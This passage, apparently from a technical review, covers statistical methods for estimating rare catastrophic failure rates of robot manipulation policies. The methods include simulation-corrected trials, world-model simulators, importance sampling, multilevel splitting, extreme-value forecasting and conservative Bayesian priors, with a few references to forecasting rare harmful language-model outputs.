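In 100 scenes run both physically and in simulation, the policy succeeds in 70% of the real trials and 62% of the simulated ones, so the correction is +8 points. If it succeeds in 65% of 10,000 further simulated trials, the corrected estimate is 73%. This is higher than 70% because the 100 paired scenes seem to have been slightly harder than average. The variance of the real results is 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21. The real and simulated outcomes differ in 12% of the paired scenes, so the variance of the paired differences is only 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.114. The margin of error therefore shrinks from ±9.0 points to ±6.7. Reaching that margin without simulation would require about 181 physical trials.

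### The saving from a given correlation

The evaluator can do slightly better by giving the simulator less weight. Multiplying every simulated result by a constant λ leaves the estimate right on average, and the variance per pair becomes

Var(Y − λf) = σ_Y² − 2λ · r · σ_Y · σ_f + λ² · σ_f²

Here σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, and r is the correlation between them across the pairs. The variance is smallest at λ = r · σ_Y/σ_f, where it equals

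σ_Y² · (1 − r²)

With unlimited simulation, the number of physical trials needed for a given precision is therefore multiplied by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.5 reduces that number by a quarter, 0.7 by about half, and 0.9 by 81%. In the cup example r is 0.75, so the best weight, λ = 0.70, would reduce it by 56%, compared with 46% for λ = 1.

SureSim uses λ = 1. If the real and simulated results have the same spread, this makes the variance 2(1 − r) times the original, so a correlation of r = 0.5 does not reduce it. In tests on artificial data, Badithela and colleagues found that an existing method that chooses λ from the data could produce intervals that missed the true value too often, because it relied too heavily on the simulator.

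### SureSim on a real arm

Badithela's team tested two policies on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One was a diffusion policy, a network that generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. It had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy that the team had trained further on seven objects. The team used software to make a 3D model of each real object from a single photograph, and took up to 2,100 more objects from a public collection for the extra simulated runs. They gave trials partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

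The team worked to raise the correlation. A single simulated run predicts a single real run poorly, since small differences in the cup's position or the policy's internal randomness can change the outcome. For each real starting position, the team therefore averaged 20 simulated runs from positions within a two-centimetre square. The results below use 60 paired samples and 90% confidence:

| Policy and test | Average real score | Correlation r | Var(Y) | Var(Y − f) | Physical trials saved |
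|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 25% | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 83% | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 98% | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, each sample was the average of five physical runs with one object, so 60 samples meant 300 runs.

The formula 1 − r² would predict savings of 49% and 35% in the first two tests. SureSim saved less, probably because its intervals have guaranteed coverage even for small samples. The paired differences can range from −1 to 1, while a score ranges only from 0 to 1, and guaranteeing coverage over the wider range takes more data.

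The guarantee also requires the paired and simulated-only scenes to come from the same distribution, which is doubtful here because the extra objects came from a different collection. In the second test, π0 averaged 82% in simulation on the models of the real objects and 77% on the extra objects. The correction cannot remove that difference, so the estimate is about 78%, compared with 82.5% in the physical trials alone. If the extra objects are harder, the estimate is almost five points too low for the real objects.

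SureSim estimates the performance of one policy. As *Beyond Binary Success* points out, methods of this kind do not yet cover comparisons between policies.

### Paired trials without a real failure

The third row of the table is closest to a rare-failure problem, and there the simulator made the estimate worse. The real policy hardly ever failed, so the real results had almost no variation for the simulator to predict, and the simulator's mistakes only added noise.

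With catastrophic failures the problem is more severe. Let s be the simulated failure rate, m the share of scenes in which only the real robot fails, and a the share in which only the simulated robot fails. The real failure rate is

q = s + m − a

Suppose the cup policy completes 300 paired trials without a catastrophe in either version, and another million simulated trials contain 20 catastrophes. The correction is zero, so the estimate is 1 in 50,000. The paired differences have no variance, which makes the simulator look perfect. But by the rule of three, the 300 pairs only show that m is below 1%, so the real rate could be 500 times the estimate. Another million simulated trials would make the estimate of s more precise but would not tighten the bound on m.

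The correlation formula doesn't help either. When failures are rare and equally frequent in simulation and in physical trials, r is approximately the share of real catastrophes that the simulator reproduces in the matching run. As in the earlier example of gripper collisions, getting the standard error down to 20% of the failure rate requires about 25 catastrophes, or 25,000 physical trials at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A simulator that reproduces half of the catastrophes cuts this to 18,750 trials. Cutting it to 2,500 would require a simulator that reproduces about 95% of them. To show with 95% confidence that the simulator reproduces at least that share, the evaluator would need to observe 59 real catastrophes, all reproduced in simulation. That would take about 59,000 physical trials, more than the 25,000 needed to measure the failure rate directly.

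Chance limits the correlation between simulated and real outcomes even when the simulator is perfect. Suppose a wine glass stands in the arm's way in 1 scene out of 100, and the arm hits it in a tenth of those scenes, depending on tiny variations that nobody can reproduce. Simulating each scene once would reproduce only a tenth of the real collisions and save about 1% of the physical trials. Averaging many simulated runs of each scene, as SureSim does, would raise the saving to about 10%.

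### Learned video simulators

SIMPLER and the simulator behind SureSim compute movements from programmed laws of physics, and someone has to build every scene. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict video, and it can start a run from a photograph of a kitchen instead of a built scene. It takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and this repeats until the run ends. A person or a vision-language model then watches the video and scores it.

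Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind retrained the video generator Veo 2 on robot data and used it to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). Each version ran in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people scored both the generated and the real runs. The study included more than 1,600 physical trials, counting further tests in altered scenes. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones.

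The team then altered the scenes with an image editor and recreated the alterations on the real table. For the best version, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce success the most, a coloured tablecloth less, and extra soft toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it was based on so few kinds of change that it could easily have been quite different.

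Published agreement has been higher since then. *PlayWorld* (2026) trains its world model on a robot's unsupervised play, *Physical Canvas* (2026) adds touch to vision, and *ProWorld* (2026) adds feedback on the robot's own position. The world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also learns from failures. All four report correlations with real success rates:

| World model | What the correlation covers | Correlation |
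|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | a range of policies, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs each | 0.877 |
| *Physical Canvas* | three policies in batches of 20 scenes, averaged over four tasks | 0.885 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | six policies in the same 90 sessions | 0.983 |

The highest figure comes from an easier test, in which the world model received the policy's whole sequence of movements, apparently recorded in the real session, so the policy never had to react to generated images. If the movements do come from a physical trial, the prediction can't replace that trial.

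### Agreement on averages and on single trials

These correlations compare success rates averaged over many runs, but the number of physical trials SureSim saves depends on agreement in individual trials. *WorldLine* (2026) measured this agreement for several world models, again with the movements given, and the best predicted success or failure correctly in 74% of runs. If half the runs succeed and both kinds of error are equally common, 74% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.48. That would save at most 23% of the physical trials, about what SureSim achieved with a conventional simulator.

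A high correlation also leaves room for large errors in the rates themselves. The line that best fits *ProWorld*'s results is

simulated success rate = 0.82 · real success rate + 10.5 points

This line gives a success rate of 10.5% for a policy that never succeeds and a failure rate of about 7.5% for one that never fails. An error of that size would hide a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

The direction of the error varies between world models. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that its baseline model tended to show the robot completing the task after a failed grasp. Extra training on altered movements reduced the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 points. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks too easy, though the comparison used only five physical runs per policy and task. The Veo simulator and Ctrl-World, another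 world model, erred towards failure. According to Gao and colleagues, Ctrl-World gets contact and movement wrong. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the failure rate in a world model is an upper or lower bound on the real rate.

### Where and why the simulated robot fails

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested whether world models reproduce the way a policy fails. Their main experiments used a conventional simulator, RoboTwin, as the reference. This let them run the reference twice and see how well it agreed with itself:

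| | Seven world models | Reference against itself |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 16 to 34 points | 6 points |
| Correlation of where in the task policies fail | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |

The success-rate correlations are much lower than those developers report for their own models. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues calculated theirs separately for each task, over five policies. A correlation across several tasks, like *ProWorld*'s, is also higher when the world model correctly predicts that some tasks are harder than others.

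Even the model with the best success-rate correlation, 0.60, had a correlation of only 0.05 for where the failures happened. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed at grasping the small block in 66% of the reference runs and at placing it in 16%. In one world model, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on the generated videos would have tried to fix the placing movement instead of the grasp.

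Zhang's team also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy fail. They selected 60 pairs of similar scenes with a sharp drop in the reference success rate from one to the other, then measured the drop again with fresh runs so that the selection wouldn't exaggerate it. The world models underestimated the change in 95% of the comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points. This matters for rare failures because they may well depend on an unusual angle or position that causes no failure in the simulator.

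### Contact and breakage

These agreement figures all concern task completion, not breakage or injury. Zhang's two types of failure are choosing the wrong action and carrying out the right one badly.

Catastrophic failures often involve hard contact, which simulators model poorly. *RoboDojo* includes physical trials partly because simulation can't fully capture contact, motor errors and sensor noise. Choromanski's team reports that contact with small objects remains difficult for the Veo simulator, and shows a generated video in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another. The runs lasted eight seconds, too short for many household tasks. Better data on contact may help. In *Physical Canvas*, training the model to track the state of the scene raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.885, with the largest gains on the test-tube and block tasks.

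Video also doesn't directly show force. Two generated videos of a gripper touching a glass can look the same until the glass breaks in one of them. A world model can learn to predict breakage only from examples, and robot data probably contain few, since testers stop the robot before it does damage. A conventional simulator calculates contact forces, but it needs an accurate model of the glass to estimate how likely a given force is to break it.

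The Veo simulator can still reveal dangerous movements. In one generated video, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on it, and the real robot did the same when the team recreated the scene with props. The video correctly predicted the arm's movement, but whether the screen would break depends on the force of the lid and the position of the scissors. Before using a simulator to estimate how often screens break, an evaluator would have to compare the simulator's predictions with real broken screens.

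## Can rare failures be searched for instead of waited for?

An evaluator can set up scenes that are likely to cause rare failures, such as a wet glass or a crowded counter, instead of waiting for those failures in ordinary trials. People do this either to find failures that developers can fix or to estimate how often failures will happen in use. If the cup robot smashes a glass in one of these scenes, developers can use that result immediately. But it can't help estimate the failure rate until the evaluator knows how often such scenes occur in use.

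### What plain sampling costs

Plain sampling means drawing trials as they would occur in use and counting the failures. The relative error after n trials is the standard deviation of the observed failure rate divided by the true rate q:

√((1 − q)/(nq)) ≈ 1/√(nq)

A policy with failure rate q fails nq times on average in n trials. Estimating q with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100/q trials. At one trial a minute without a break, that takes ten weeks for a rate of 1 in 1,000 (100,000 trials) and 190 years for a rate of 1 in a million.

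Simulation can also be too slow. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) wanted 1,000 examples of a simulated lunar lander missing its landing pad. The lander missed about once in 1.8 million runs, so they needed two billion runs, which would take one processor core 520 days.

### Testing slippery glasses more often than they occur

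Importance sampling draws failure-prone conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Let d(x) be the frequency of condition x in deployment and g(x) its frequency in the test. Each failure in condition x counts with the weight w(x) = d(x)/g(x), and the estimate from n trials is

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · fᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if trial i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average because the test frequencies cancel:

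Σₓ g(x) · [d(x)/g(x)] · P(failure in x) = Σₓ d(x) · P(failure in x)

The right-hand side is the failure rate in deployment. The cancellation works only if g(x) is above zero for every deployment condition in which the policy can fail.

Suppose the cup robot also racks wine glasses. One glass in 100 is soapy, and the policy drops and breaks 10% of the soapy ones but never a dry one, so its breakage rate is 1 in 1,000. The tester makes the glass soapy in half the trials. Each broken soapy glass then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a broken dry one would have 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In 1,900 trials, about 950 glasses are soapy and 95 of them break, so the estimate is 95 · 0.02/1,900 = 0.1%. The variance of one weighted result is 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.02² − 0.001² = 0.000019, so the relative error over 1,900 trials is 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 trials for the same precision.

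The method saves fewer trials if dry glasses sometimes break too. If one in 10,000 does, the true failure rate is 0.11%. In 91% of tests, no dry glass breaks in the 1,900 trials and the estimate stays near 0.1%. In the other 9%, at least one breaks, and a single break adds about 0.1 percentage points, doubling the estimate. Getting the relative error down to 10% now takes about 17,800 trials, because the tester has cut back on dry-glass trials, which turned out to matter.

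The method also breaks 95 glasses, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. A tester can use plastic glasses, but there is no equally easy substitute for a person's hand in the robot arm's path, so most of this work happens in simulation.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks the path to a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, describe a version called subset simulation. The evaluator scores each simulated run by how close it came to failure and sets a series of thresholds, each closer than the last. The failure rate is then a product:

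q = P(reaching threshold 1) · P(reaching 2, given 1) · … · P(failure, given the last threshold)

If the failure is the arm touching someone's hand, the procedure could go like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs and find the distance that the closest 10% came within, say 20 cm.
2. Take those 100 runs and make small changes to them, for example to the hand's position. If a changed run still comes within 20 cm, keep it. Otherwise count the old run again. Continue until there are 1,000 runs. (The changes follow a rule, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, that keeps the conditions in their natural proportions.)
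3. Find the distance that the closest 10% of the new runs came within, and repeat.
4. Stop when at least 10% of the runs touch the hand, and multiply the stages together.

Six stages with a probability of 10% each multiply to a failure rate of one in a million. If all the runs were independent, 6,000 runs, with 1,000 in each stage, would give a relative error of √(6 · 0.9/(0.1 · 1,000)), or 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same error. The real reduction in runs is smaller because a slightly changed run resembles the one it came from. Helal and Elvira also warn that too few runs in a stage can make the result badly wrong. A physical tester can hardly use the method, because they would have to recreate a near miss to the centimetre and then vary it.

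### Learning which disturbances cause a failure

Many things can vary at every moment of a run, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's speed, so nobody can choose good test frequencies for all of them by hand. Delecki and colleagues, in their paper on importance sampling, train a small neural network to choose them. At each step the network sees the state s of the simulated system and picks a disturbance x. The weight of a whole run is the product over its steps:

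w = Πₜ d(xₜ | sₜ) / g(xₜ | sₜ)

The SPAIS method simulates a batch of runs and favours those that came close to failure through fairly likely disturbances. It then retrains the network to produce more runs like them, and repeats the process. The final estimate uses all the runs.

They tested it on four simulated systems, with ten repetitions of 50,000 runs each. The last two columns give the average error as a share of the true rate:

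| System | Failure rate | Plain sampling | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum balanced upright | 1 in 51,000 | 81% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian crossing | 1 in 17,000 | 28% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 1 in 45,000 | 54% | 18% |
| F-16 fighter avoiding the ground | 1 in 15,000 | 74% | 9% |

Plain sampling would need roughly one to nine million runs to match these errors. The "true" rates are estimates from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs contained about 196 failures, so that reference rate is uncertain by about 7%, about the same as SPAIS's measured error.

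An older technique, the cross-entropy method, did worse. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and hardly varied between repetitions, so running the method again would not have revealed the error.

None of the four systems had to interpret camera images, and their disturbances were short lists of numbers with an assumed distribution. A cup policy reacts to everything in view, which is much harder to describe in that form.

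### An upper bound from weighted trials

An estimate that is right on average can still be far too low in one test. The Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't apply to weighted results, because they are no longer simple zeros and ones. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that does, for any number of trials N. They draw a share α of the trials from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the natural distribution, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure rate is at most

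Z̄ + √(2V · ln(2/β)/N) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here Z̄ is the average weighted result and V its sample variance. The draws from the natural distribution also protect against a badly chosen region. In one of their tests, a simulated drone had to stay within a range of heights, and the learned region missed some of the failures.

For the drone, a million simulated runs gave a bound of 1.38% at 99.9999% confidence, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. The true failure rate was about 1.37%. In a simulated car-braking test with a failure rate of 0.85%, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain sampling. These gains are modest, and neither failure rate is very low.

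The formula is less favourable to small tests. For the 1,900 trials with wine glasses, it gives a 95% upper bound of 1.02%, ten times the estimate. Nearly all of that comes from the last term, which allows for unseen breakages of dry glasses, each weighted by 1.98. A plain test of 1,900 trials with two broken glasses would give a bound of 0.33%, and the weighted bound is lower only beyond about 150,000 trials. Bounding the soapy and dry glasses separately and adding the results gives about 0.5%, which is still higher than the plain test's bound. Using more soapy glasses makes their estimate precise but leaves fewer trials for dry ones, and 950 trials without a breakage can't show that a dry glass breaks less often than about 1 in 300.

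### Finding many kinds of failure

Developers who want to fix a policy need examples of all the ways it fails. Search methods that look for the worst or likeliest failure tend to find one and then keep returning to it. The lunar lander test was part of Delecki and colleagues' evaluation of DiFS, which tries to avoid this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The model produces a whole sequence of disturbances, aimed at a requested closeness to failure:

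1. It first trains on natural disturbances, each labelled with how close the simulated run came to failure.
2. It then generates sequences for closeness levels between the current threshold and actual failure.
3. The simulator runs them and measures how close each one really came.
4. The threshold moves to take in the closest half of the new runs (the closest 30% for an F-16 test), and the model retrains on every run so far within the old threshold. The cycle ends when the threshold reaches failure itself.

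After 100,000 simulated runs, 67% of the sequences that DiFS generated made the lander miss its pad, and DiFS had generated failures similar to 88% of the 1,000 reference failures. Another method, adaptive stress testing, produced failures more often (91%), but they resembled only 3% of the reference set, so a developer using it would have collected many nearly identical crashes. On the F-16 test, where a run has 1,200 separate disturbances, DiFS covered 98% of the reference failures and adaptive stress testing covered 0.2%.

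All five test problems were simulated, and the controllers followed hand-written rules. The 67% describes disturbances chosen to cause failures, so it isn't useful as a failure rate.

### Searching near the failure boundary

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) maps where a robot arm starts to fail instead of collecting individual failures. It tested a scripted pick-and-place program, not a learned policy, in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator. The search varied eight properties, including the object's mass, its friction and the number of obstacles. The first stage spread 20,000 runs evenly over the possible values, 10,000 on each of two arms. The second stage ran one of the arms, the Franka Panda, 10,000 more times in the ranges where it had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. The whole search took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

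Kim then fitted a model that predicts the risk of failure from the eight properties. Given one failed and one successful run, the model from the first stage assigned the higher risk to the failed one 75.4% of the time. With the second stage it did so 78.0% of the time. Some of this small gain may simply come from having twice as many runs of that arm. The fitted boundary, where half the runs fail, is a formula for the friction needed to hold an object of mass m in kilograms:

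friction = (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m)

An object of 100 grams needs a friction coefficient of 0.43, and one of a kilogram needs 0.82. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the kilogram, which doesn't fit the formula.)

A 50% boundary is a sensible target for someone who wants to know which objects a robot can handle, but rare failures lie elsewhere. The Franka arm failed in two thirds of the first-stage runs and collided with something in about a tenth of all its runs, so plain sampling would have measured either rate well. A policy that breaks something once in 10,000 trials may have no region with a 50% failure rate, which would leave the second stage with nowhere to concentrate its runs. One of Kim's findings does matter for safety, though. At low friction the arm mostly ran out of time, and at high friction the most common failure was a collision, so better grip made failures rarer but more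 serious.

The map may also hold only for the simulator that produced it. One version of GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 97.65% of runs on a benchmark in another simulator but in none of ROBOGATE's 68 test scenarios.

### Predicting failures from edited images

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, do without a simulator. Their method, RoboART, predicts how much a change in the scene will hurt a policy by showing the policy edited photographs:

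1. An image generator edits photographs from the start of ordinary runs, for example by adding a person next to the table or turning the light blue. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
2. The policy's network processes each edited image, and the software measures how far the result lies from those for familiar images.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the image counts as an anomaly. The threshold is set so that the share of anomalies among unedited images equals the policy's normal failure rate.
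4. The predicted success rate under the change is one minus the share of anomalies among 100 edited images.

The team checked the predictions on a real arm, in more than 500 trials of two grasping policies under 12 changed conditions. Without these changes, both policies succeeded about 65% of the time. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the height would matter far more. The rank correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, with average errors of 10 and 19 percentage points. Majumdar and colleagues describe the larger error as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. But that noise would cause an average error of at most 9 points, so it could account for nearly all of the 10-point error but only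 about half of the 19-point one.

The predictions were good enough to improve the policy, and the team didn't need to know how often conditions such as blue light occur in kitchens. They recorded about 100 extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART ranked worst for one policy. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. Its success rate also rose under lighting and backgrounds that the new demonstrations didn't include.

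RoboART can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object that looks the same. Its errors of 10 points or more are far too large for it to detect a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. It also predicts failed grasps, not harm. It seems most useful for deciding which conditions to test in physical trials.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A harmless trial contains more information than the word "harmless". If the tester records how close the arm came to a hand in each trial, the closest calls may show how fast the risk is falling off. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a forecast of this kind for language models. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share S of trials with a score above τ eventually falls off along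 a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

Jones's team fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it to scores that are too rare to appear in the test.

Suppose that in 1,000 trials the cup robot's arm comes within 14 cm of the tester's hand once in 100 trials and within 8 cm once in 1,000. Coming 6 cm closer is then ten times rarer. If that trend continues, the arm will touch the hand about once in 21,500 trials, whereas the rule of three would only show that the rate is below 1 in 334. But the trend is estimated from only the ten closest approaches, so its slope is uncertain by about a third. If the rate actually falls tenfold every 4 cm, contact happens once in 100,000 trials, and if it falls tenfold every 8 cm, once in 10,000.

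For language models, the score reflects the probability that a prompt produces a harmful response. Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

### When ordinary trials and disasters are not on one scale

The extrapolation assumes that a disaster is a more extreme version of what happens in ordinary trials. This is plausible if the arm could hit the hand because small errors in its movement sometimes add up. It is wrong if the arm normally keeps its distance because the policy recognises hands, but hits the hand in the one trial in 5,000 where a tea towel covers it. A test of 1,000 trials has an 82% chance of including no such trial, and the recorded distances would then look the same as if the policy did not have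 this flaw.

The trend in the distances can also change before it reaches contact. If a protective stop halts the arm 5 cm from any hand it detects, ordinary errors never cause contact, however the distances are distributed above 5 cm. Contact then happens only when the stop fails, and the distances contain no information about how often it does.

In May 2026, Schwarzer and Niekum separated the forecast error into random noise, error from the curvature of the tail, and error from rare kinds of input that are missing from the test. They tried eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

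They also tested the method on a simulated agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal, which they say was the method's first use on anything other than a language model. Only about 0.15% of the grids contained traps. A test of 96 grids usually included no grids with traps, while the 1,920 grids representing deployment included about three, so the forecast missed the danger for the same reason as with the tea towel.

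They address this by changing the agent rather than the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, and penalise the agent when its results on the test set are a poor guide to its results on the deployment set. On the grids, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, which was no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for better performance. The special training had an advantage there only after they also corrected both forecasts for their typical error, which raised the factors to 52 for the special training and 26 for ordinary training. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, the special training reduced the error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training.

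These experiments didn't include a physical robot. The training needs risk scores for deployment-sized sets of tasks, which for the cup policy would mean thousands of scored runs, most likely in simulation.

### Unknown frequencies and unsearched conditions

An importance-sampling estimate is only as accurate as the deployment frequencies used to compute its weights. If 3% of glasses are soapy instead of 1%, the policy breaks three glasses in 1,000, and more trials won't correct the tester's estimate of one in 1,000. Measuring the share of soapy glasses to within 10% takes about 10,000 observations, but a camera over a few ordinary sinks can collect them much more cheaply than robot trials.

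The frequency of a combination of conditions is harder to estimate. If 1% of glasses are soapy and the light is dim 10% of the time, a soapy glass in dim light occurs once in 1,000 trials, provided the two are unrelated. If people only wash glasses in the evening, it could be once in 100. Eight properties with ten ranges each have 100 million combinations, too many to measure the frequency of each. ROBOGATE's first stage instead spread its runs evenly over the values, which is reasonable for a search, but the Franka arm's 33% success rate therefore doesn't describe any particular factory.

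A search also covers only the conditions someone chose to vary. RoboART's 12 changes included a person near the table but not a heavier object, while ROBOGATE varied the object's mass but included no people. Neither search would find failures where the policy mistakes a reflection in the window for a second cup. Even if a search put the failure rate from the conditions it covered at one in a million, ordinary trials in real kitchens would still be needed to bound the failure rate from everything else.

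## Can other evidence make up for missing trials?

A laboratory that has run 100 harmless trials of the cup policy usually knows more about it than those trials show. It may have tested earlier versions or fitted the arm with a force limit. An evaluator can express this knowledge as a Bayesian prior, rely on a safety device that works independently of the policy, or start with a few robots and add more as they log more hours without causing harm.

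### A hundred harmless trials and two priors

A Beta(a, b) prior for the catastrophic failure rate q, with a imaginary catastrophes and b imaginary harmless trials, becomes Beta(a, b + 100) after a hundred real harmless trials. If a = 1, the probability that q is below some value x is

1 − (1 − x)^b

Suppose one analyst starts from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and an optimist starts from Beta(1, 999), which has an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000:

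| | 95% upper bound before the trials | After 100 harmless trials | Chance that q is below 0.1%, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 95% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| Optimistic prior | 0.30% | 0.27% | 63% | 67% |

The uniform prior gives almost the same bound as the rule of three. The optimist's bound is about a tenth of that, but it was nearly as low before the first trial. The analyst with the uniform prior would need 998 harmless trials to reach the optimist's prior. If the optimist publishes only the final 0.27% bound and the number of trials, readers may well credit the trials with a result that came mostly from the prior.

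### Littlewood and Strigini on strong prior beliefs

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made this argument about safety-critical software. They describe the prior belief about the hourly failure rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After t₀ failure-free hours, the chance of another t hours without a failure is

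[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

For an observer with no prior knowledge, a policy that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running another t hours without failure. Fifty failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance of lasting another fifty.

If a = 1, the median time to the next failure is b + t₀, so the prior contributes b hours and the test contributes t₀. In one published example, an observer tests for 1,000 hours and wants a median of a million hours. The other 999,000 hours have to come from the prior, so the observer must practically believe in the million-hour median before testing.

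A developer might justify such a belief by pointing to a good track record. Littlewood and Strigini treat each earlier product as a trial of the development method. If all n earlier products met the requirement, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the chance that the next one does is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten out of ten policies met the requirement, the eleventh would have a 92% chance of meeting it. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. A long failure-free test strengthens the case, but they don't expect the combination to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

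### The worst prior that fits a partial belief

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one statement about the failure rate, such as "I am 99% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000." Engineers might be able to defend a statement like this, though few could defend a complete Beta distribution. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with the statement gives the most pessimistic answer.

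Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from an expert who is sure, with probability 1 − x, that the failure rate is at most y. The probability that the next trial fails is the average of q over the expert's prior. The average is largest if the whole probability 1 − x sits exactly at y and the remaining x sits at a failure rate of 100%:

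(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy

For x = 1% and y = 0.01%, this is 1.01%. An expert who is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore can't rule out a 1% chance of failure on the next trial, almost all of which comes from the expert's doubt.

Bishop's team examined informal reasoning they had met in safety assessments. An assessor who is 99% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 may treat the much weaker claim, that it is below 1 in 1,000, as certain. By the formula, the chance of failure could still be ten times 1 in 1,000. The assessor would need to be about 99.9% confident in the stronger claim to justify using 1 in 1,000.

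### What harmless trials add

The worst case above includes a policy that fails every time, which a single harmless trial rules out. After n harmless trials, the doubt has to sit at some lower failure rate r that could plausibly have survived them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give the bound on the chance that the next trial fails. If the prior confidence is θ that the failure rate is at most ε, the bound is

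[θ · ε(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ) · r(1 − r)^n] / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − r)^n]

where r takes whatever value makes the result largest. For ε = 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these bounds:

| Prior confidence | No trials | 10 harmless trials | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.6% | 0.29% | 0.038% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.38% | 0.049% | 0.014% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.045% | 0.014% | 0.010% |

The first hundred trials help a lot because they make it implausible that the policy is very bad. But after those trials, the bound is still about 20 times higher with 50% prior confidence than with 99%. More trials can never bring the bound below 0.01%, because the expert gave no information about rates below that.

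Zhao's team mainly studied a different question, namely how many failure-free miles a self-driving car needs before an assessor can be 95% confident that its death rate is below a required value p. The worst prior now puts the doubt just above p. For small rates and a required confidence c, the number of miles is approximately

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

They took the death rate for human driving from Kalra and Paddock's study as p, and set the developers' goal, ε, a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence that the cars meet this goal, 69 million miles are enough, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The requirement rises to 476 million miles if prior confidence is only 10%.

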